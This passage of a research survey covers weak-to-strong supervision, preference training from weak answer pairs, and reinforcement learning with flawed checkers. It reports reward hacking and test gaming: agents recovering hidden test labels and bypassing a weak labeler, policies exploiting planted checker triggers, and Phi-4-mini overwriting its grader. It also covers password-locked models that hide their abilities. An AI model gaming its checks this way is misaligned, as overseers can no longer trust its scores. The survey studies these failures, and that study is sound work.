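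In experiments with image classifiers on four datasets, when the labeler had seen few unusual examples, giving the student more of them reduced its gain. The labeler is least reliable on those examples, so adding more of them probably exposes the student to more of the labeler's systematic errors, even though balanced data normally helps a model ignore the background.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a training objective less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The numbers may not carry over to language models, but the mechanism is plausible there too, because developers want to use weak supervision on hard or unfamiliar prompts, which are likely to be rare in the judge's training data.

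### Weak demonstrations and hidden abilities

In most of these experiments, the student chooses between two labels, but preference fine-tuning has to improve long written answers, which can be wrong in many more ways. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied written answers from models whose full ability they knew. They trained each model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password.

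A few good demonstrations were often enough. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Good demonstrations in one area also tended to unlock performance in others, even when the experimenters had locked each area with a different password.

Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did much less. The locked models trained on them did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their full ability, and using more demonstrations didn't solve the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a developer who tests a model for a dangerous skill by fine-tuning it on an older model's answers may therefore greatly underestimate the skill.

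Rewarding correct answers worked better than training the model to imitate weak ones. The experimenters let the locked model write its own answers, scored them as right or wrong, and trained it on the best. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining bugs. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model started by imitating a very weak model, because the locked model then almost never produced a correct solution to reinforce. The results may overstate how easily training recovers abilities that a model fails to show for other reasons. The experimenters had trained the models specifically on these tasks before hiding the ability, which probably made it easier to recover.

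A similar contrast appears when the teacher has itself been trained with reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher whose accuracy on AIME had risen from 28.5% to 51.3% through training with a checker. The 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7%, and training it to match the teacher's output probabilities lowered its score to about 50%.

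They then based the reward for each word the student considered writing on how much reinforcement learning had changed the teacher's probability for that word. The reward was the logarithm of the probability after training divided by the probability before, so a word whose probability had doubled got a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, regardless of how likely it had been at first. With a KL penalty toward its own starting model, the student reached 63.1%.

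The method relies on the same identity as DPO and separates what the teacher learned in training from the limitations it already had. The original reward came from checking answers against known solutions, so the student did not surpass that signal. The student was already better than its teacher, and copying the teacher's behavior made it worse, but learning from the teacher's changes improved it further.

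### Fixed labels and the missing search for errors

In nearly all these experiments, the labels are fixed before the student starts training, so the student may copy the labeler's mistakes but cannot cause new ones. In preference fine-tuning, the policy writes the answers that are judged, so it can learn to trigger new mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models but did not study this stage, leaving open whether a weakly supervised reward model would stay accurate when a policy is optimized against it. Le and colleagues went slightly further and used their reward models to choose the best of four answers, but four attempts give little chance of finding a rare exploit. Even the GRPO runs with weak mathematical answers used one fixed answer per problem, so the student could not get a different one accepted.

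In two of the four procedures in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to a weak model's preferences and used reinforcement learning to train a stronger policy against it. They then looked for comparisons where the strong model confidently favored the wrong answer while the weak model was unsure. These errors were most closely associated with high variance in the strong model's scores, which they suggest using as a warning sign. They call the errors "blind-spot deception", but their measure counts confident mistakes and does not test whether a model is trying to mislead. The measure also uses existing pairs of answers, so it cannot detect a policy that has learned to write new answers that the reward model overrates.

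The AI agents in the Anthropic study were more like such a policy, because they could repeatedly submit work and see the score. Wen and colleagues found that the agents exploited this in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which let them bypass the weak labeler. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also recovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the behavior only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours of research.

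## Experiments with preference pairs in which both answers are weak

Raters can prefer one answer to another even when both are bad. Researchers have used such preferences to train models on pairs in which both answers are worse than what the model could already write. If the model still improves, it writes better answers than those it trained on, which is one of the four meanings of surpassing the signal.

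### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model, even when imitating the better answer would make it worse. The main model they trained was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions but not yet fine-tuned on preferences. Two smaller Llama 3.2 models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, answered about 265,000 varied prompts. The experimenters always labeled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred, without comparing the individual answers.

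| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, author of the rejected answers | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, author of the preferred answers | 75.7% |
| Student before training | 76.0% |
| Student after imitating the 1B model | 46.4% |
| Student after imitating the 3B model | 70.3% |
| Student after DPO on the pairs | 81.5% |

Imitation pulls the student toward the answers it trains on. DPO only raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so the student can keep moving in the same direction after its own answers surpass the better one.

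Geng and colleagues tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. Preference training can therefore move the count beyond that of either answer in a pair, but the pairs contain no information about where to stop.

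In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it came without any preferred answer being better than what the model could already produce.

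### The main experiment

Tülu's developers built their preference data from the answers of 22 models, some much larger than the student, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the answers. Training on that data raised the student's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. Training instead on pairs that preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised the average to 63.4.

This is an impressive saving, but it isn't the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis. The 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, and scored much higher on the MATH benchmark (63.1% against 31.2%). The student's MATH score rose to 42.6%, so it may just have been catching up with the Qwen model. A pair of smaller Qwen models gives a better test.

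| Benchmark | Qwen 0.5B (rejected) | Qwen 1.5B (preferred) | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.2 | 66.2 | 76.0 | 79.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.2 | 59.7 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 28.8 | 44.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 32.2 | 45.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.3 | 14.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 60.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
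| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.2 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 34.3 | 45.8 | 57.2 | 59.3 |

On the first four benchmarks, the student was well ahead of both models and still improved. But the gap between the two models doesn't reliably predict the gain on each benchmark. On coding, the student got worse even though the gap was large, and on DROP, it improved slightly even though the preferred model was the weaker one.

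Several controls support the general finding. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead did no better, with an average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, and with a different training algorithm. When Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, the student's gain grew with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off.

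### What the labels distinguish

Labeling answers by their author has a simple mathematical consequence. Write $p_L(y)$ for the larger model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $p_S(y)$ for the smaller model's. If each model wrote one of two answers $a$ and $b$, the odds that the larger model wrote $a$ are

$$\frac{p_L(a)\,p_S(b)}{p_L(b)\,p_S(a)}.$$

These are the odds that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns when the reward is $r(y)=\log(p_L(y)/p_S(y))$. With unlimited data, the ideal policy for DPO is therefore

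$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_L(y)}{p_S(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers that the larger model gives more often than the smaller one. Suppose the larger model solves a problem 60% of the time and the smaller one 30%. At $\beta=1$, training doubles the weight of right answers and multiplies the weight of wrong ones by 40/70. A student that was right 80% of the time would become right about 93% of the time, whereas imitating the larger model perfectly would lower its accuracy to 60%.

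So the labels needn't contain any information about answers at the student's level, as long as the difference between the weak models still points toward better answers there. It won't always, even if the larger model is better on average. Suppose the smaller model makes a particular mistake 5% of the time and the larger one 20%, perhaps because the mistake takes some sophistication. Training then multiplies that mistake's weight by four, but the right answer's by only two.

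Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a much simpler model that answers yes-or-no questions by weighing many features. Each model is a direction in the space of features, and its error rate is proportional to its angle from the true direction. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The better teacher is closer to the true direction, so this difference points partly toward it, but it also includes the teachers' errors. With many features, the errors of randomly chosen teachers are nearly perpendicular to the student's, so they do little harm early in training. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 features.

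The improvement can be tiny, though. If all three models' errors are perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at 80.2%, and training for too long takes it down to 57%, below both teachers. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction and the student's point in an unrelated one, most of the teachers' error cancels and the student can reach 87%. Two models from the same family probably share many mistakes, which may help explain why such pairs work as well as they do.

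### When the difference points the wrong way

In safety tests, for example, the Qwen 3B model was easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B model, so the labels favored the less resistant model. The appendix of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the student's average resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The labels probably don't fully explain this drop, because the Llama pair also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was the more resistant model. Tülu's original preference data lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all the datasets were partly responsible.

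Training also made the student worse when the preferred answers came from the 72B Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, all of which were much stronger than the student. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO made good behavior less likely, because the probabilities of both answers fell during training.

A bigger problem is that two models differ in style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if the preferred model uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, looking at that feature alone identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

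$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%, checking for bullet points is enough to get 80% of the labels right. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. In the real data, Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B 82% of the time. With other models, a simple classifier that looked only at formatting could tell the two models' mathematics answers apart perfectly.

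Curci and colleagues got much worse results than Geng and colleagues. Conventional preference data, with answers from many models ranked by a language-model judge, raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT from 38.75 to 43.55, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Students of up to 8 billion parameters also gained less from a fixed pair of models than from the conventional data, and half of them got worse. Length doesn't explain Geng and colleagues' success, since the preferred answers in their data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Curci and colleagues' evidence that style differences between the answers caused the failures is indirect, because they did not remove those differences and retrain. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four students but left their scores well below those from the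 conventional data.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Nemotron-4B write solutions to mathematics problems and trained the larger Nemotron-8B on four kinds of preference pair. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised its accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones also gave a small gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. However, the gain from reversed labels makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the ranking. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that reversed labels did harm.

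### Replications with weaker sources

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only source models that did worse than the student. Each of the three pairs of source models improved Qwen3-8B's average on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, from 72.5 to 73.3 with Llama models, 74.7 with Qwen3 models and 77.2 with DeepSeek-R1 models. Training a separate set of weight changes on each pair and merging the three sets raised the average to 79.3, while training on all the pairs together raised it to only 74.9. Merging may work partly because it tends to average out the different model families' quirks of style.

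These gains came from quite inaccurate labels. Checking the final answers showed which response was better in only about a fifth of the pairs. In those pairs, the size-based label was right about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks, similar to how often a typical reward model agrees with people, and 84–89% of the time on tasks where the model had to search for information.

Training on answers from one pair of search models, both from the ZeroSearch family, lowered the student's score on a set of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so had learned different things. They could detect the drop because the questions had known answers. On tasks that nobody can check, a developer would have to trust that the larger model was better in the relevant way.

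### Use in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the method to train its open model Olmo 3, with a much larger gap between the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training a 7B development model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. After DPO, the model was also more likely to solve a problem from the AIME competition at least once in up to 32 attempts, so the training did more than make its existing successes more consistent.

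Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, so only the rejected answers were weak. The result shows that training on a contrast between answers can still help after imitation stops helping, but the student did not surpass the model it learned from. According to *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects newsletter post about the release, the developers of another open model, SmolLM3, had arrived at a very similar method.

The method needed some adjustment in practice. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, list problems including length bias and models that called themselves ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The final recipe combined pairs labeled by authorship with pairs ranked by a judge, and deliberately included weak models among those the judge compared.

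### Other ways to learn from a difference

Robotics researchers had already used rankings to outperform demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which fits a reward function to ranked demonstrations, much as RLHF does with ranked answers, and then trains a policy to maximize that reward. For two of three simulated robots, the policies did significantly better than the demonstrations at every demonstration quality tested. A sequel, D-REX, produced rankings automatically by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an imitation of the demonstrator, on the assumption that more noise meant worse behavior. Brown and colleagues also tried both methods on Atari games.

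This approach suits running, because whatever makes a slow run better than a slower one usually makes a fast run better too. This is less true of written answers, where a little more detail may improve a very short answer but spoil a long one.

In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) train a larger model without preference pairs. They compare a small model's probabilities before and after preference fine-tuning and train the larger model to change its own probabilities in the same direction. Learning from a 1.5B model this way raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, from 39.7% to 49.6%. But the small model had learned from ordinary preference data, so the larger model's answers were not necessarily better than that data could distinguish. Feng and colleagues' method is similar but uses a teacher trained by reinforcement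 learning.

A weak model can also supply the labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models with at most 0.5 billion parameters on a fraction of a human preference dataset and had them label the rest. Giving more weight to their confident labels produced better results than using human labels for the whole dataset. But a reward model scored the answers, and each result comes from a single run, so it isn't clear that people would prefer them.

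### Writing better answers without ranking them well

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen et al., 2024) found that most of the leading preference-tuned models of the time assigned higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. A model that optimized its training objective perfectly would have done much better.

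They attribute much of the shortfall to DPO's objective, which measures each answer's probability relative to its probability under the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one. Training can cut that ratio to 10, a large improvement by DPO's measure, but the model will still rank the rejected answer higher.

A model can therefore learn to write better answers even though its probabilities don't reliably show which of two given answers is better. This can happen because the policy needs to favor good answers only among those it is likely to write, and the answers in a preference dataset often come from other models. The two abilities are still related, since Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy and win rate were strongly correlated while a model remained close to its starting point. A model that gives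 a good answer a low probability may still be able to recognize it as good. Probabilities depend on length and wording as well as quality, and a model asked directly to compare two answers may judge them quite differently.

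## Training with checkers: planted errors, empty rewards and exact rewards

The experiments described so far mostly used fixed labels or answer pairs, so they could not show what happens when a policy learns to trigger its judge's mistakes.

Checkers make this question easy to study. A researcher can take arithmetic problems with known solutions, deliberately corrupt the reward, and track both true accuracy and the corrupted reward throughout training. Human ratings usually have no true score to compare against.

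Checkers in ordinary use make mistakes too. According to *Checking the Checkers*, programs that check final answers to math problems mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit, four configurations of popular checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference answers. Unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect code, because a few tests can't catch every bug.

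### Random flips

Rad and colleagues tested their theory of random errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as correct and flipped some of them at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
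| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where $J$ crosses zero, as the theory predicts, but the collapse in the last row is surprisingly fast. By their equation, a judge with a $J$ of −0.1 should initially move the policy less than a third as fast as either judge with a $J$ of 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even if they were on the right track. These extra false negatives would lower $J$ further.

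The two judges with a $J$ of 0.3 also gave different results, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. According to their equation, when 87% of answers are wrong, the judge that never accepts a wrong answer moves the policy about 2.3 times as fast as the judge that accepts every right one, because the first judge's rare acceptances are much more informative. Once the policy is mostly right, the second judge moves it faster. So for random errors, their conclusion holds mainly for hard problems.

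Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used more noise on mathematics. They flipped the reward for whole questions, so every wrong answer to an affected question received 1 and every right answer received 0. With 40% of questions flipped, $J$ is only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. If the model began with the same 5% accuracy on its training problems, only about 7% of the first answers rewarded were right. With 50% flipped, $J$ is zero, and training failed.

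Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust and collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. $J$ was still 0.4, so a positive $J$ evidently does not prevent collapse in every starting model. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning ability, since Llama also did worse without noise.

How the errors are grouped also matters. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which flipping up to 15% of verdicts a whole group at a time lowered validation reward by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO compares answers within a group, which may explain the difference. If all eight answers to a problem are right and one verdict flips, that correct answer gets an adjusted reward of −2.65. If all eight verdicts flip, the rewards remain equal, so the policy doesn't change.

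Lv and colleagues also tested reward models of different accuracy on open-ended questions, a setting closer to preference fine-tuning. GPT-4o compared the answers, and the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4% over the one trained with a 75% accurate reward model. A 65% accurate reward model produced a clearly worse policy.

### Wrong labels that the policy already favors

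Random flips are a fairly mild test because the policy can't learn when they will happen. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead replaced reference answers with wrong answers that a model had given. Training then rewarded the policy every time it made a mistake it was already inclined to make.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of replaced labels rose. With every label replaced, the trained model was 8.6 points less accurate on MATH-500 and 11.4 points less accurate on AIME than one trained on clean labels. Its reasoning on AIME problems was also about 30% shorter. Training algorithms modified to tolerate noise didn't help much. With half the labels replaced, they all scored at least 3.1% below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

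Even the "100% noise" labels contained some correct information. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

The apparent conflict between this result and the robustness that Lv and colleagues found comes from the different kinds of error in the two experiments. Random flips partly cancel over many questions, but a wrong label that matches the policy's own mistake reinforces that mistake throughout training.

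### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors that depended on what the policy wrote. Their task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could generate unlimited problems and check every answer exactly. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
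|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

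Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The policy stopped using the formatting mark and then learned normally. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

False positives were worse. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer was earning a reward by about step 50, so there was almost nothing left to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. The same happened with "Certainly". The policy started its answer with the word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but getting the sum right no longer affected its reward. The ceiling argument predicts this plateau when a judge cannot tell answers apart.

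The "python" trigger did far more damage because the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output containing an arbitrary number, rather than just inserting the word. A right answer and an answer containing "python" earned the same reward. Training favored including the word because the policy could do that every time, while it initially got the sum right only about a fifth of the time.

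To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average adjusted reward that GRPO would give the answers containing it if the true checker did the scoring. In the earlier example of eight answers with two right, the right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. A phrase that appears in one right answer and two wrong ones therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.19, and a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has one of −0.58.

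They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

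A phrase that usually goes with right answers becomes more common as the policy improves, even if it starts out rare. Eventually every answer contains it and accuracy levels off. If a phrase that goes with wrong answers is common enough at the start, the false reward spreads it and accuracy collapses. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering. If the phrase is rarer, ordinary learning removes it before it can spread. The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but one was harmless and the other, which was roughly twice as frequent, caused total failure.

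The checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The result also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger, which ruined the other models, had no effect on it.

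A trigger that works only some of the time is much less harmful. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, accuracy partly recovered. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Using the true checker occasionally also helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty checker gave them all the same reward, so only the true checker still provided a training signal.

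These patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the task is very simple, and the experimenters chose triggers that worked on every problem. Real checkers may not have weaknesses that can be exploited so consistently.

### Leaky test suites

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. A later project generated about 105 extra tests for each. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, keeping everything else the same, then used the extra tests to score both sets on held-out problems. He decided on the main analyses before collecting the data.

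With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the better tests did, but the models trained on the better tests ended up only 0.20 points more accurate (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The leaks inflated the measured success rate without making the policy noticeably worse.

Trivial leaks don't explain this. An audit of every answer that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones found that about 48% were genuinely wrong programs. Most of the rest failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted answer, every accepted answer failed the extra tests, so the whole positive update went to such answers.

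The share of rewarded answers that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, even in runs twice as long. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that the reward selected existing mistakes and did not teach new exploits. A likely reason is that each leaky problem accepted different mistakes, so the policy had no general trick to learn, whereas in the planted experiments a single word worked on every problem.

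Developers can find such leaks before training. Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from the starting model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit predicted quite accurately where false rewards would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% elsewhere.

Two smaller models from other families gave broadly similar results. But all the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The main runs lasted 400 steps and raised held-out MBPP accuracy by less than 3 points, which left little room for better tests to show a benefit. A stronger policy trained for longer might find exploits that these models couldn't.

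Other natural checkers have general weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes a logic benchmark in which the model is supposed to infer a rule, but the checker tests only whether the model's output labels the examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of hard tasks. In a coding environment where Phi-4-mini could overwrite its grader, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems.

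Across 58 studies, that synthesis finds that the structure of the errors matters more than their frequency. It also explains some apparent exceptions, such as a study in which random errors lowered scores by up to 30.7 points, when in theory they should only slow learning. That study used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, both of which can keep the policy from reaching the accuracy it otherwise would. It also left out a standard limit on the size of updates, and restoring the limit recovered about 6 points. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and few models exceeded 32 billion parameters.

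### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A reward assigned by coin flip has a $J$ of zero, so on average it should teach the model nothing. Rewards negatively correlated with the right answer could help too. Random and other spurious rewards often didn't help Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

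Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a standard part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but the limit removes more of the increases for rare tokens, so the model drifts slightly toward what it already tends to write.

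In Qwen2.5-Math, one such tendency is to reason by writing code without running it. Random rewards raised the share of answers that do this from 65% to over 90%, and the model's answers are more often correct when they use code. A very similar behavior ruined accuracy in the "python" experiment. Amplifying a habit can help or hurt depending on how well the model does it, and a random reward provides no information about that.

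*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes the evidence. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word, or nearly so, for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated problems that no model could have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

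Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They derive a bound on the bias from clipping and argue that it is too small to teach the model anything, although clipping does make the policy's answers less varied. They also find gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. They argue instead that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and are less likely to do harm.

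Mao, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) by training two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen text. The task was newly generated school mathematics. Each row covers 16 runs.

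| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even when both versions learned from the same answers, so the number of mistakes that happened to be rewarded can't fully explain the difference. Something about the later version made it easier to improve.

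The best runs are weaker evidence than the average gain of 13.7 points in the last row, which does not depend on selecting the best run. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% accounts for almost all of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. A developer would need correct answers to know which run to keep, and using them would bring back the information that the random reward lacked.

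Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. The prompt evidently brought out a way of answering that some runs then happened to reinforce.

Lv and colleagues got a similar effect with a reward that ignored correctness but was not random. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a small reward each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the 75.9% reached by rewarding correct answers. It then declined because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for an answer.

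These results are evidence against the premise that a model can learn about quality only through the reward. A model may have useful habits that it doesn't use consistently, and almost any training that makes it use them more will raise its accuracy. But such gains are unreliable. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen model's coding accuracy by only 0.6 points. Oertell and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards do not consistently help and can make reasoning worse. When testing a weak judge, it is worth also training with random rewards, because an improvement that random rewards can match is not evidence that the model learned anything from the judge.

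### Exact rewards and the limits of the starting model

When the checker makes no mistakes, it no longer limits how good the trained model can get, but the starting model may. Researchers usually study this second limit with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@16 of 56%.

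Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with checkers mainly raises pass@1. They found that, given enough attempts, the starting model solved at least as many problems as the trained one. On this view, training makes the model choose its good solutions more consistently but doesn't give it new ones. Rad and colleagues cite this finding in support of their theory that a model can never learn an answer that starts with zero probability.

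Egashira and colleagues measured pass@k before and after training on their arithmetic task with a perfect checker, and their two models give different answers.

| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 16 attempts |
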